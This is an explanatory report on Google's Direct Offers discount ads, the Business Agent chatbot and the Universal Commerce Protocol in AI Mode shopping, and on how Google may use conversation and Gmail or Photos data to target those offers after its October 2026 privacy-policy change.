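# Google's Direct Offers Ads and Business Agents in AI Shopping

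## What Google announced in January 2026

On 11 January 2026, Google announced two tools for retailers, Direct Offers and Business Agent. Direct Offers is an ad format that shows selected shoppers a discount or other deal while they look for products in AI Mode, Google Search's conversational interface. Business Agent is a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions on Google Search in a retailer's name. Google launched both together with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that lets AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person, buy from online shops.

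Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs Google's advertising and commerce business, presented the whole package in a single post, *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed in an agentic shopping era* (Srinivasan, 2026). The protocol is a technical standard, the chatbot is a service for merchants, and only Direct Offers is an ad. A reader could easily take all of it for advertising, because the post appeared under the heading "Google Ads". Telling the three apart takes some knowledge of how products reach shoppers on Google.

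### How products reach AI Mode

AI Mode accepts questions as text, speech or pictures. A model from Gemini, Google's family of language models, writes an answer with links to web pages and takes follow-up questions. To prepare the answer, the system divides the question into subtopics, searches for all of them at once across several data sources and combines the results, a process Google calls "query fan-out". In January, Srinivasan gave the example of a shopper who wants a modern, stylish rug for a busy dining room, often hosts dinner parties and needs something easy to clean. In ordinary search, that person might look separately for styles, washable materials and prices. In AI Mode, one request can cover all of this, and Google learns more about the buyer from it than from a search for "dining room rug".

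AI Mode is separate from AI Overviews, the short AI-written summaries on Google's normal results page, although the same ad campaigns can appear in both. Google offers AI Mode in more than 200 countries and territories, but ads in it have spread far more slowly. Google began testing them in the US in May 2025 and added a batch of ten countries, including India, Canada and Australia, in October 2026, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*.

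The products in an AI Mode answer come from the Shopping Graph, Google's database of products and the shops that sell them. According to Google, each listing includes details such as availability, materials, colours, sizes and reviews. In April 2026, Google (2026) said the database had more than 50 billion products, 2 billion of which were updated every hour. *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, a Google post for the 2025 holiday season, already had the same two figures, so they are better read as a rough guide to scale than as a current count.

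Retailers supply their side of this data through Merchant Center, the Google service where they keep product information and promotions. They mainly provide a product feed, a structured list of their products with attributes such as price, availability and condition. In January, Srinivasan also announced dozens of new attributes, including answers to common questions about a product, accessories that fit it and possible substitutes. Google planned to start with a small group of retailers and to use the extra data in AI Mode, the Gemini app (its general-purpose chatbot) and Business Agent.

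A feed on its own buys no advertising. For that, a retailer opens a Google Ads account, links it to Merchant Center and sets up a campaign. The types of campaign differ mainly in how much the advertiser decides:

- In a **Search campaign** the advertiser picks keywords and how closely a query must fit them. Exact match and phrase match stay near the meaning of the chosen words, while broad match lets Google include related searches. AI Max, an optional layer on top, lets Google's models extend the reach of the campaign further.
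- In a **Shopping campaign** there are no keywords to pick. Google uses the attributes in the feed to work out what the retailer sells and which searches suit it, as Google's *About Product data* sets out.
- In a **Performance Max campaign** the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and a feed. Google's software then chooses where the ads run, across Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and the company's other channels, and how much to bid. Google's *About Performance Max campaigns* describes it as access to all of an advertiser's Google Ads inventory from one campaign.

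Shopping ads, which show products from the retailer's feed, can run through either of the last two types, according to Google's *About Shopping ads*. When Google (2025) announced the first tests of ads in AI Mode, it made Performance Max, Shopping and broad-match Search campaigns eligible. Advertisers already running one of these needed no new setup to appear there.

Advertisers commonly pay for such ads by cost per click, which means they pay when someone clicks on the ad but not when someone only sees it. Google's *Cost-per-click (CPC)* distinguishes the maximum bid from the actual charge. A rug seller who bids up to $2 for a click will normally pay no more than that, and often much less. The seller can set the bid by hand or leave it to Google's software.

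An organic result is shown without payment to Google, while a sponsored result is an ad that Google labels "Sponsored". Both can appear in the same AI Mode answer and concern the same product. *What to expect in digital advertising and commerce in 2026* (Srinivasan, 2026), a letter from February, described a test in which AI Mode first recommends products by relevance and then, underneath, shows a sponsored unit with retailers that sell them. In the rug example, the rug could then be an organic recommendation while a shop had paid to appear as the seller.

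### The Universal Commerce Protocol

Without a common standard, a shop that wants to sell through several AI agents needs a separate technical connection to each of them. With one, each shop and each agent needs to build only one connection. Google developed UCP as such a standard with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and more than 20 other companies endorsed it, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe, Best Buy and Zalando. The protocol connects the interfaces where people shop with retailers' systems and payment providers. It also works with three existing standards: Agent2Agent for messages between agents, the Model Context Protocol for linking AI models to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol. Its first use on Google was native checkout, which lets a shopper buy from an eligible US retailer with Google Pay without leaving AI Mode or the Gemini app. The retailer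 remains the seller of record, the business that legally makes the sale, and Google assures merchants that they keep their customer data and the relationship after the purchase. However, Search Engine Journal's *Google Announces AI Mode Checkout Protocol, Business Agent* pointed out that a person could research, compare and buy a product without ever visiting the retailer's site. None of this worked yet on the day of the announcement. By 11 February, Google was rolling out checkout for Etsy and Wayfair, with Shopify, Target and Walmart to follow.

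### The ad and the chatbot

Direct Offers is an ad format that shows discounts to selected shoppers in AI Mode. A retailer enters a deal, such as 20% off, in its Google Ads campaign settings, and Google's software decides when to show it based on purchase intent, its estimate of how close a shopper is to buying. The deal appears under the label "Sponsored deal". In the February letter, Srinivasan called the format a "new monetization experience" and explained that it lets a business make an offer to one shopper "without changing what they offer everyone else", so other shoppers still see the list price. The format started as a pilot with a limited set of advertisers. The first partners were the pet-supplies chain Petco, e.l.f. Cosmetics, the luggage maker Samsonite, Rugs USA and merchants on Shopify, a platform that hosts online shops. Ginny Marvin, who speaks for Google Ads to advertisers,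 said at the launch that Direct Offers works alongside Performance Max and standard Shopping campaigns, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Direct Offers Ads & Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026).

Google still called Direct Offers a pilot in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026), published on 20 May, which added Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal to the list of participants and promised bundles and travel deals. Google's *Direct Offers*, the product page for advertisers, says that Performance Max and AI Max users can now create offers in Google Ads. Access had clearly widened since January, but parts of the format were still in trial. *Google Ads tests new Direct Offer asset for AI Mode promotions* (Adegbola, 2026) reports that in October Google Ads was testing a new "Direct Offer asset", which advertisers use to supply a promotion for AI Mode.

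Business Agent is a chatbot that shoppers can open from a button on a brand's profile after searching for the brand by name. They can ask it what a rug is made of or whether a shoe runs small. The version Google launched in January was not an ad, and retailers could set it up without an ad campaign. They manage it in Merchant Center or through an app on Shopify. It went live on 12 January with the home-improvement chain Lowe's, the craft-supplies chain Michaels, the second-hand marketplace Poshmark and the sportswear brand Reebok. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Merchant Center Business Agent* (2026) reported the launch that morning. Other eligible US retailers could switch on and customise their own version.

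Business Agent was less new than the announcement suggested. Google's *Get started with Business Agent* says that a chat feature on brand profiles had used Merchant Center data to answer questions since 2025 in the US, Canada, Australia and India. Business Agent added the retailer's colours, greeting and tone of voice, and it draws on the retailer's website as well as Merchant Center data. In January, Google had promised but not yet released several of the more ambitious features: training on a retailer's own documents, offers for related products, and purchases inside the chat.

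The chatbot is "not an ad" in the sense that a retailer does not buy the chatbot's place on its brand profile through an ad campaign. It is still supposed to help drive sales, according to Srinivasan, who compared it to a virtual sales associate. On 20 May 2026 Google announced a paid version, Business Agent for Leads, which puts the chatbot inside an ad. The company planned to bring it to Search in the following months. A "lead" is a potential customer whose interest a business can follow up. In Google's example, a student comparing universities clicks "Chat" in an ad and asks questions instead of filling in a form. The name Business Agent has since covered both an unpaid feature and an ad, so shoppers have to check where the chat opens to know which one they are using.

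### Milestones, May 2025 to December 2026

From late August 2026 most of the dates below are those of reports in the trade press, and the change itself sometimes came earlier.

- **21 May 2025:** Google announces tests of ads in AI Mode, in the US only, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Come To AI Mode & AI Overviews Desktop* notes.
- **11 January 2026:** Srinivasan announces UCP, Business Agent and the Direct Offers pilot.
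- **12 January 2026:** Business Agent goes live in the US with its first retailers, as Search Engine Roundtable reports.
- **11 February 2026:** Srinivasan says that native checkout is rolling out for Etsy and Wayfair.
- **20 May 2026:** Google announces Business Agent for Leads and adds native checkout to Direct Offers.
- **31 August 2026:** Shopping ads appear as a carousel inside AI Mode answers, reports Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Inline Shopping Carousel Ads & Single Ad Unit*.
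- **16 September 2026:** Merchants can start to let shoppers move a UCP cart to the shop's own site, reports Southern (2026), in *Google UCP Update Lets Merchants Enable Cart Transfer To Site*.
- **7 October 2026:** US retailers begin to get a hub for joining UCP from Merchant Center, reports Schwartz (2026), in *Google Merchant Center UCP Integration Hub*.
- **7 October 2026:** Adegbola reports the test of a Direct Offer asset in Google Ads.
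- **28 October 2026:** Google extends ads in AI Mode to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions, reports Schwartz.
- **29 October 2026:** Google appears to be testing a mix of sponsored and organic products in AI Mode, reports Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*.
- **5 November 2026:** Native checkout is expanding to Canada, reports Osmundson (2026), in *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada*.
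- **12 November 2026:** AI Mode gains ads for local retailers, with four sponsored placements in one answer, reports Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*.
- **4 December 2026:** Google confirms that exact and phrase match keywords can trigger ads in AI Mode, reports Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews & AI Mode*.

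## How a Direct Offer reaches a shopper

In Google's example, AI Mode has already found a shopper several stylish, washable rugs for a busy dining room, and the shopper only needs a reason to buy one now. Srinivasan (2026) argued in *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed* that people are often ready to buy only if they get a great deal, and a Direct Offer lets a rug shop supply one. Nick Fox, who runs Google's search, maps, commerce and ads division, gave a similar reason in a May interview with the website tipsheet.ai, which the trade site PPC Land summarised. He said people now ask longer and more specific questions, so a retailer can aim a discount at the moment when someone is looking to buy.

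Google has explained fairly well what the retailer enters and what the shopper sees. It has said much less about how the software picks the shopper, and very little about how the discount gets from the ad to the checkout.

### Entering the offer

Take a shop that sells a rug for $300 and wants to offer 20% off. At the launch in January, retailers entered such a deal in the settings of their ad campaign. Ginny Marvin, Google's ads liaison, then made three points for advertisers, which Search Engine Roundtable published:

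- Direct Offers works alongside Performance Max and Standard Shopping campaigns, and for the time being it appears in one specific product view.
- Google's AI decides when to show an offer, so retailers don't have to write rules about who needs a discount.
- The AI will never "invent" a deal. It relies strictly on the retailer's verified Merchant Center feed and the promo codes the retailer uploads.

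A single offer therefore depends on two systems, since the campaign is in Google Ads while the rug's listing and price are in Merchant Center. None of Google's announcements lists the fields of a Direct Offer, but ordinary Merchant Center promotions give a fair idea of them. *Explaining promotion* (Rijo, 2026) describes such a promotion as structured data that Google displays beside the price. It has six required fields and can run for at most 183 days. Because the start, end and conditions each have their own field, software can check the promotion and remove it when it expires.

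The shop also has to link the promotion to the right products. Google's set-up guide, *Promotions on Shopping Ads*, tells retailers to give each promotion an ID and add that ID to every eligible product in the feed. It's easy to make a mistake here. If the ID is missing, the rug gets no discount, and if it's on the wrong product, the shop discounts a rug it meant to sell at full price.

A promotion can cap the discount. Google's *Promotions policies* gives the example of 20% off with a maximum of $50, so a shopper buying a $300 rug would save $50 instead of $60. Google may rewrite the promotion's title to show the cap. In May, Direct Offers gained "value limits", which according to Google's product page keep deals active "without overspending". That sounds more like a limit on the shop's total discounts than a cap on each order, but Google doesn't define the term there, and a shop that guesses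 wrong could give away far more than it planned.

The Direct Offers pilot was much harder to join than ordinary promotions. According to Google's *Get started with Promotions*, retailers in 13 countries can run promotions if they have an active Merchant Center account with at least one active product and a claimed web address, though sellers connected to a marketplace are mostly excluded. Direct Offers started only in the US. *Agentic Commerce*, an early 2026 article by the ad agency Accelerated Digital Media, described the pilot as still in alpha, an early test stage, and said that even agencies in Google's Premier Partner programme had no access.

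### Checking it against Merchant Center

Google reviews the offer and the products it covers before an ordinary promotion goes live. Marvin's phrase "verified Merchant Center feed" suggests that Direct Offers rely on similar checks, though Marvin did not describe them.

A check at the start can't catch later changes. Google's *Shop with AI Mode, use AI to buy and try clothes* presents the Shopping Graph as fresh and accurate because it is updated hourly. Each update covers only about 4% of the listings, so at an even pace it would take 25 hours to update them all. Google probably updates some listings much more often than others, so this average is a poor guide to any one rug, but a price can still be out of date for a while. Suppose the shop raises its price from $300 to $330. With a 20% discount, an ad that still uses the old price shows $240, while the shop's checkout charges $264.

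Promotions can become outdated in the same way. Turner (2026), in *Direct Offers in AI Mode*, warns that a promotion that has ended can still be eligible if it remains in the feed, and advises retailers to send Google every change within minutes. Turner writes for a company that sells feed-management software, so the advice is also a sales pitch, but the risk is real because Google works from a copy of the shop's data.

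### Choosing the shopper

With a conventional "rules-based" offer, the shop might send 10% off to everyone who leaves a full basket without buying. With a Direct Offer, Google's AI decides who gets the discount, based on what Marvin calls "shopper intent and market context". Marvin did not explain "market context", which could mean competitors' prices, the season or something else. CEW UK's *Google pilots AI-powered 'Direct Offers' for retailers*, an article from a beauty-industry network, reports that Google's Gemini 3 model uses signals from the shopper's conversation and clicks.

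So the shop sets the size of the discount, and Google decides who gets it. The software can mistakenly withhold the offer from someone who would have bought the rug at $240, or give $60 off to someone who was about to pay $300. Marvin said the format should drive "incremental conversions", meaning sales that would not have happened otherwise, but gave no figures. The shop would have trouble checking this on its own, because a discounted order looks the same whether or not the shopper would have paid full price.

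It is also unclear what happens when two rug shops both have a suitable offer. According to Accelerated Digital Media, keywords do not trigger Direct Offers, no conventional auction governs them, and advertisers can't pay to make the AI recommend their products over others. The agency had no access to the pilot and was interpreting Google's announcements. Its claim about keywords fits what Google has published, but its claim about auctions is more doubtful because the format works alongside campaigns that bid for placement.

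### Seeing the deal

In January the offer appeared in what Google calls the product viewer. The rug shopper apparently had to look at a particular product before the discount came up. The deal was labeled "Sponsored deal", in line with Fox's principle, from the tipsheet.ai interview, that ads should be "always clearly marked and clearly separated". The shopper can tell from the label that the deal is advertising, but not why they got it or that someone else may be seeing the same rug for $300.

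In May, Google extended the placement from the product viewer to the AI Mode answer itself, where the discount can appear next to other relevant products. A discount in the product viewer helps to close the sale of a rug the shopper has already picked out, while one in the answer can affect which rug they pick. Google's product page still describes the audience as shoppers who are "ready to buy", but it also says that retailers can now feature discounts "during exploration", when a shopper may be far from buying. Google has not said whether the software now accepts weaker signs of intent or can identify likely buyers before they have chosen a product.

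### Redeeming it

Google does not explain in its announcements how the shopper gets the $60 off. For comparison, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Retailer Panel Deals & Loyalty Benefits & Shopping Ads Discount Codes* (2025) describes a "discount code" link in ordinary Shopping ads that opens a box with the code and a button to continue to the shop's site.

In Turner's more specific account, the shopper taps a button to buy with a one-time code, and the discount applies automatically through Google Pay. If the shop has not set up native checkout, the shopper goes to its website and redeems the offer there. This account is plausible but weak evidence, because Turner cites no Google document for it. Turner also writes that the May changes turned Direct Offers "from a pilot into a default revenue lever", although Google was still calling it a pilot that same week.

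Marvin mentioned only "specific promo codes", which could be single-use or reusable. People share discount codes, so a reusable one could end up on a coupon site within hours. The shop would then be giving 20% off to anyone who looked for the code, which defeats the purpose of a private offer.

Earlier mistakes can also surface at redemption. If the promotion has expired, the shop's checkout may reject the code and show a price of $300 instead of the advertised $240. If the rug has sold out, the shopper can't use the discount. Google's promotions policies forbid retailers from adding costs to a discounted purchase that they don't charge on other purchases, such as a handling fee only for orders with the code. Google wrote that rule for Merchant Center promotions in general. It would make sense for it to cover Direct Offers too, but the announcements don't mention it.

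### Paying for it

CEW UK reports, without giving a source, that pilot advertisers pay per click through their existing ad budgets and billing. Srinivasan's launch post and February letter contain no billing terms, and neither does Google's product page.

Cost per click is still the most likely pricing model. Direct Offers works alongside Shopping and Performance Max campaigns, where advertisers commonly pay per click, and Google probably had little reason to build a new payment system for a small pilot. If CEW UK is right, when a shopper clicks and buys, the rug shop pays for the click on top of the $60.

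It is unclear how Google sets the price of a click. In an ordinary campaign, the price depends on bids. If Accelerated Digital Media were right that no conventional auction applies, Google would have to set the price another way, and the agency does not suggest how. It is also unclear what Google charges for when the shopper uses native checkout. A click normally takes the shopper to the retailer's site, but with native checkout the shopper never leaves Google. Google might charge for the tap that opens the offer, the tap on the buy button, or the sale itself. CEW UK's report describes the January pilot, so it can't settle this.

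### Bundles and other changes from May 2026

At first a Direct Offer was just a discount. In May, Google announced that brands would soon be able to upload several kinds of promotion, including giveaways and local coupons, along with a list of eligible products and limits that the AI must respect. Brands can also use a tool called AI Brief to reach the right audiences. Gemini then builds a deal for the specific search, such as a bundle of products. Adegbola (2026), in *Google expands Direct Offers with AI-generated bundles, native checkout and travel deals*, reports that the choice of deal depends on the shopper's query and on browsing behaviour inside Google's AI search.

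For the dining-room shopper, Gemini might combine the rug with a non-slip pad. Suppose the shop has uploaded two promotions, 20% off rugs and a free pad with any order of $250 or more. The $300 rug qualifies for the pad at full price, but not at its discounted price of $240. Whether Gemini may offer both depends on which price counts, and the shop may never have thought about it, because until now a person decided which promotions ran together. Turner sensibly recommends that retailers spell out minimum order values and "stacking" rules, which determine whether a customer can use several promotions on one order. The shop should also work out the cost of the most generous combination its rules allow, since Gemini may well offer it.

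With bundles, a shopper can see a deal that nobody at the shop has looked at, which is hard to square with Marvin's January promise that the AI will never "invent" a deal. The promise can still hold if inventing means making up a discount the retailer never approved, since the shop approved both the 20% off and the free pad, and Gemini only combined them. But in the fuller version of Marvin's post that Accelerated Digital Media quotes, the promise appears under the heading "You maintain full control" and refers to the specific promo codes that the retailer uploads. A retailer who read this in January could reasonably have expected shoppers to see only deals it had written itself.

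The retailer controls the parts of a bundle and sets its limits, but Gemini chooses the combination. Even this narrower form of control depends on how well the guardrails work. In its May posts, Google does not list the available guardrails, say whether retailers can preview a bundle before it runs, or say who bears the cost if Gemini breaks a rule. Until Google answers those questions, "full control" is too strong a description.

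Google Ads also has a separate feature that uses coupons retailers never uploaded to it. From 12 October 2026, it applies coupons that Google finds on a retailer's own website to some Search and Performance Max campaigns, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google Ads will auto-apply website coupons to some campaigns from October 12*. The feature covers campaigns with location assets, the additions to an ad that show where a business is, and Google enrols them unless the advertiser opts out. Google re-checks the coupons within 24 hours, so a withdrawn coupon might stay in an ad for up to a day. These coupons are not Direct Offers, and Google does not invent them, but the safeguard in Marvin's promise was that retailers upload their offers to Google Ads. If Google ever used these coupons in Direct Offers, the promise would need rewording.

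Google also said in May that travel companies such as Booking and Expedia would soon be able to show special offers while someone plans a trip with AI Mode. Hotels can manage their offers in Hotel Center, which handles room rates much as Merchant Center handles products. Outdated data could be an even bigger problem for hotels than for retailers, because a hotel may have only one room left at the advertised rate.

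### The October asset and the state of the pilot

In Google Ads, an asset is a piece of content that the system can add to an ad, such as a headline, an image or a promotion. According to Google's *About promotion assets*, advertisers using ordinary promotion assets can already pick an occasion from a list and choose the dates, weekdays and hours when the promotion may appear. These assets run with Search ads and two kinds of YouTube video ad.

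The "Direct Offer asset" that Adegbola reported on 7 October 2026 lets advertisers aim a promotion at shoppers with high purchase intent inside AI Mode. The advertiser decides when an ordinary promotion asset can run, but a Direct Offer also depends on Google's estimate of the shopper's intent. A separate asset could make set-up easier, because the offer would become a regular part of the campaign rather than a special arrangement for pilot partners. How it relates to the promotions already in Merchant Center is less clear. A shop that enters 20% off in one place and 15% in the other would need to know which discount applies.

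Direct Offers is most likely still a pilot, at least in part. It has clearly moved beyond the closed alpha of early 2026. But in May, Adegbola wrote that it "remains in pilot for U.S. advertisers", even as Google let more of them create offers. The October test of a basic set-up tool suggests that Google was still working out how advertisers should enter their offers, which is hard to reconcile with a full launch before then.

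### Buying the rug without leaving Google

Native checkout lets shoppers buy without visiting the retailer's website. Google's two posts of 20 May differ slightly on whether it was ready. In one, Google said it had already added native checkout to Direct Offers, but listed this under what was coming soon. In the other, *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026), Google said that shoppers would "soon" be able to buy on the spot when a brand with UCP shows a Direct Offer. Most likely the connection existed but few shoppers could use it yet. PPC Land counted only 26 sites that had implemented UCP by late May, so most Direct Offers then probably still sent shoppers to the retailer's own site to buy.

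UCP defines four roles in a purchase: the platform where the shopper buys, the business that sells, the credential provider that holds the shopper's payment details, and the payment service provider that processes the payment. Google fills two of them here. AI Mode is the platform, and Google Wallet holds the card and the address. The rug shop is the business, and it brings its own payment provider. Google's FAQ for developers and the screens in Srinivasan's February letter show roughly how the purchase works:

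1. The shopper taps the buy button on the rug. Google asks the shop's server to create a checkout and passes on the delivery address that the shopper selects.
2. The server checks whether the rug is in stock and whether the shop delivers to that address. It sends back the shipping cost and tax, or an error code if something is wrong.
3. AI Mode shows a screen headed "Review your order". Before paying, the shopper also has to accept the shop's terms and conditions.
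4. Google Pay supplies a token, an encrypted package of payment data, and the shop's payment provider processes it. The provider must be able to handle Google's tokens, but the shop doesn't need Google Pay on its own website.
5. AI Mode shows "Order complete". Google and the shop continue to exchange data about the order afterwards.

The shopper still approves the purchase, even though this is called "agentic commerce." Fox said in an interview that he expects people to stay involved in most purchases, but that full automation might suit things like paper towels.

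The live exchange with the shop's server solves some of the problems with stale data. Google makes the retailer responsible for checking stock in real time, according to its FAQ. If the rug sells out during checkout, the server has to report it, and Google tells the shopper to try another option or come back later. If the shop can't deliver to the shopper's address, the server can mark the error as recoverable, and Google then asks for a different address. Without that marking, the shopper gets an error screen and can't complete the purchase.

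The FAQ has no example of a discount that expires between the ad and the payment. Presumably the shop's server sets the final price, just as it determines whether an item is in stock, and the shopper would then see $300 instead of $240 on the review screen. That is better than finding out after paying, but the shop would still not have honoured the advertised discount.

Universal Cart raises a similar problem. Google announced it in May as a single cart for products from different retailers that works across Search, the Gemini app, Gmail and YouTube. Shoppers can pay there with Google Pay or transfer the items to the retailer's site. A shopper might add the discounted rug on Monday and come back on Thursday. Google does not say in its post whether the Direct Offer would still apply then, or whether it would carry over to the retailer's site.

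The retailer is the seller of record, so the customer is legally the retailer's. The retailer's own terms cover the purchase, and it may contact the buyer again under the usual privacy and consent rules. An opt-in for marketing messages during checkout was planned but not yet available when Google wrote the FAQ. Google also says that native checkout does not affect how it ranks a retailer's products, but those products gain a buy button that others lack.

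In practice, Google keeps much of the relationship with the shopper. It runs the conversation, the offer and the checkout screens, and the order appears on the shopper's "My orders" page at Google. The rug shop learns who bought the rug but loses the chance to show that person its own site. Google keeps its copy of the standard order data indefinitely, unless the shopper asks to have it deleted.

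## What Google knows about the shopper

To decide who gets a discount, Google's software needs some way to tell a shopper who is ready to buy from one who is only looking. Google has not published a list of the signals it uses. Marvin's "shopper intent and market context" is little help, because intent is the very thing the software is trying to estimate. Google has been more open about the data behind its ads in general, and much of that could apply to Direct Offers too. For each possible input, the evidence looks like this:

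| Input | Direct Offers | Ads in AI Mode generally |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the query | Google says so, for the choice of deal | Google says so |
| Earlier turns of the conversation | Trade press only | Google says so |
| Clicks | Trade press only | Google says so for its personalised ads as a whole |
| "Market context" | Google says so, without defining it | Not mentioned |
| Account activity | Not stated, but likely | Google says so for its personalised ads as a whole |
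| Gmail and Google Photos | Not stated, but possible | Google says so since October 2026 |

### The search and the conversation

Google writes on its product page that Gemini looks for the most compelling deal "for that specific search", so the shopper's words affect which deal appears. The words very likely also affect whether a deal appears, since someone who types an exact model and size is usually closer to buying than someone who types "rug ideas".

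The best evidence that Google uses earlier messages in a conversation is a passage from its advertising help, quoted by Schwartz. According to the passage, ads in AI Mode can appear when "a search or conversation has commercial relevance", including, in the US, after follow-up questions. Only CEW UK links the conversation to Direct Offers specifically, and it doesn't cite a Google document. CEW UK is probably right, because Gemini has to read the earlier messages anyway to answer a follow-up like "does it come in blue?"

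CEW UK also mentions clicks, and Adegbola refers to browsing behaviour. A click was nearly required when offers appeared only in the product viewer, but a shopper may see an offer in the AI Mode answer without having clicked on anything.

Unlike the others, "market context" may not be about the shopper. It might mean competitors' prices, which Google already has in the Shopping Graph. The software could then hold back the rug shop's 20% discount until a rival undercuts the shop, but this is a guess.

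Google can learn far more about a shopper from a conversation than from a keyword. If a shopper types "washable dining rug" into ordinary search, Google learns the product, the room and one requirement. It would need other data to tell whether the shopper is ready to buy now or will spend months deciding.

In AI Mode, the same person might start by asking for a washable rug for a dining room where they often have guests. They then narrow the search to 8 by 10 feet and no more than $350. Next they ask if the rug can arrive by Friday of next week, because family is coming to stay. They mention that their last washable rug curled at the corners, and ask if this one will too. Finally, they ask whether the $300 rug is better than a similar one for $240.

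Google now knows the shopper's budget, deadline and two doubts, all of which the shopper volunteered to get a better answer. The deadline is probably the best sign of intent to buy, because people who are just browsing rarely need delivery by Friday. The doubts suggest what might close the sale. A price of $240 would resolve the last question, but a discount wouldn't address the worry about curling corners. The budget shows that the shopper could pay the full $300, which would help anyone deciding how big a discount to offer.

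The software can misjudge whether a shopper is ready to buy. The shopper might be asking for a friend, or might have already bought a different product. Google's announcements don't include figures on how many of the people it judges ready to buy actually do.

### The account behind the search

Google also has records of the shopper's activity before this conversation. Its privacy policy lists search terms, interactions with ads, purchases, synced Chrome history and activity on other companies' sites and apps that use Google's services. The most relevant record for shopping is Search Services History. According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, it can include queries, results viewed, AI Mode responses, uploaded images and clicks on ads. It can also include data from apps the user has connected.

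Google says this history helps personalise ads, depending on the user's settings. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* explains that the setting for this history is replacing Web & App Activity for Search. It starts switched on for everyone who had the older setting on, so many people will have it on without having made a new decision.

None of these pages mentions Direct Offers. Google probably uses the same data for these discount ads as for its other personalised ads, but this is an inference.

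### The policy change of 16 October 2026

For years, Google promised not to show "personalized ads based on your content from Drive, Gmail, or Photos". Before 2017, it had scanned free Gmail accounts to target ads and faced lawsuits as a result, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole*.

Personal Intelligence made Google's promise not to base ads on users' emails harder to keep. This opt-in feature lets AI Mode and the Gemini app use data from connected apps such as Gmail and Photos. It started in AI Mode in January 2026 as an experiment for paying US subscribers, who were to receive an invitation to try it, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*. When it reached all US users in March, Google said AI Mode would stay free of ads for these users for now, but that it expected to show them ads later. In mid-2026 a reporter asked whether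 Google was using Personal Intelligence to target ads elsewhere, such as in ordinary search. A spokesperson answered, "That's not the case today," according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails*.

The privacy policy that took effect on 16 October keeps the old promise but no longer applies it to people who "choose to make data from these services available" to other Google services with personalised ads. *Google makes a privacy policy exception* (Sood, 2026) reported the change a week later. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), by the Taiwan-based anoni.net community, identifies two related edits using Google's comparison of the old and new versions. Google added that Search may process some of the data from these apps to personalise content, "including ads". The description of ads based on a user's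 "interests and activity" now also mentions "personalized content from Google services".

Google's own example of the exception is Personal Intelligence in Search. It applies roughly as follows:

1. An adult with a personal Google Account connects Gmail or Photos to Search. A single connection covers all Search services, including AI Mode, Maps, Shopping, Flights and Hotels.
2. The user asks a question, and AI Mode looks up relevant details. For clothing, Google says, these might include past purchases found in Gmail and the user's preferred brands.
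3. Search may then use the summaries, excerpts and inferences it has drawn from the emails and photos to choose ads.

Google says ads will not be based "directly" on the inbox or photo library. But on the same help page, it says of the summaries, excerpts and inferences that "That same info may be used to show you ads". Because this includes excerpts, text from an email may still be used for ads. In an answer about AI training, Google says that if an email is short or especially relevant, the summary may be the email itself. Google doesn't say whether that also applies to ads. If it does, the ad system could receive more or less the whole text of a two-line delivery notice.

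The rug shopper's Gmail might contain the receipt for the rug that curled, showing the shop, date and price. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Fast Company that email shows travel plans, purchases and life events, and often predicts behaviour better than browsing does. Lai offered no data, but a receipt is better evidence than a search of what someone pays for rugs.

Google says that advertisers get no access to the inbox or photos, and that Google does not personalise ads by sensitive categories such as health, religion or sexual orientation. Ghedin (2026), in *Blink and you missed it*, reads the exception as covering anything a user shares with Gemini as well as AI Mode. This reading is probably too broad, because Google's new wording names only Search as using the data for ads, and Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, reports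 that Google does not use data from the Gemini app for ads. The policy also includes Drive, but on 1 November the anoni.net community found that users could not yet connect it to Search.

TechSpot reports that by late October, Google had started testing ads in AI Mode for people with Personal Intelligence switched on. Direct Offers are AI Mode ads, so a shopper's email could now help decide who gets a discount such as 20% off, though Google has not said that it does.

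In April, Google offered the connection only in the US. By 1 November, it was also available in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macau, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia and other places, but not in mainland China. Photos was not available everywhere. Of the places named here besides the US, only Singapore and Malaysia were among the countries where Google announced AI Mode ads in October. In Japan or Taiwan, the exception would therefore probably affect ads in other parts of Search first. Direct Offers began only in the US, so for now the combination of private email and private discounts mainly concerns shoppers there.

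### Switching it off

Users have several settings to choose from, and each does something different:

- To cut Search off from Gmail and Photos, they open "Data & privacy" in their Google Account, then "Personalization settings", then the page for Personalized Recommendations in Search services. Under "Connected Content Apps" they can disconnect Google Workspace and Google Photos. The Gemini app can keep its own access.
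- On the same page they can turn off Personalized Recommendations altogether. Search can still use their location, age and previous searches, according to Shah.
- Turning off Search Services History stops Google from saving new searches and AI Mode answers to the account. Google can still use the old history until the user deletes it or it expires.
- Turning off personalised ads in My Ad Center stops ads based on the user's activity. Connected apps may still feed the AI features, as TechSpot points out.

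Most of the coverage recommends disconnecting the apps, but this limits Personal Intelligence (Mehrotra, 2026, *Google changes its Workspace privacy promise on ads*). The switch in My Ad Center looks like the better choice for someone who wants the assistant without the targeted ads, but it may not stop Direct Offers. If Google picks an offer using only the current conversation, it may not count the offer as a personalised ad.

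Disconnecting an app doesn't erase the data Search has already taken from it, and neither does deleting the original email. Google warns users of this when they disconnect, and says it can still use the existing data for ads. To remove the data, users have to delete it from Search Services History. Otherwise it stays there until the auto-delete date they chose, or indefinitely if they chose to keep it. Google also keeps data for up to four years to train its AI models, after separating it from the account.

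### Whether opting in is consent to ads

In its defence, Google told Ars Technica that connecting apps is entirely opt-in, according to the anoni.net community's summary. That is true, and someone who never connected Gmail or Photos to Search doesn't have to change anything.

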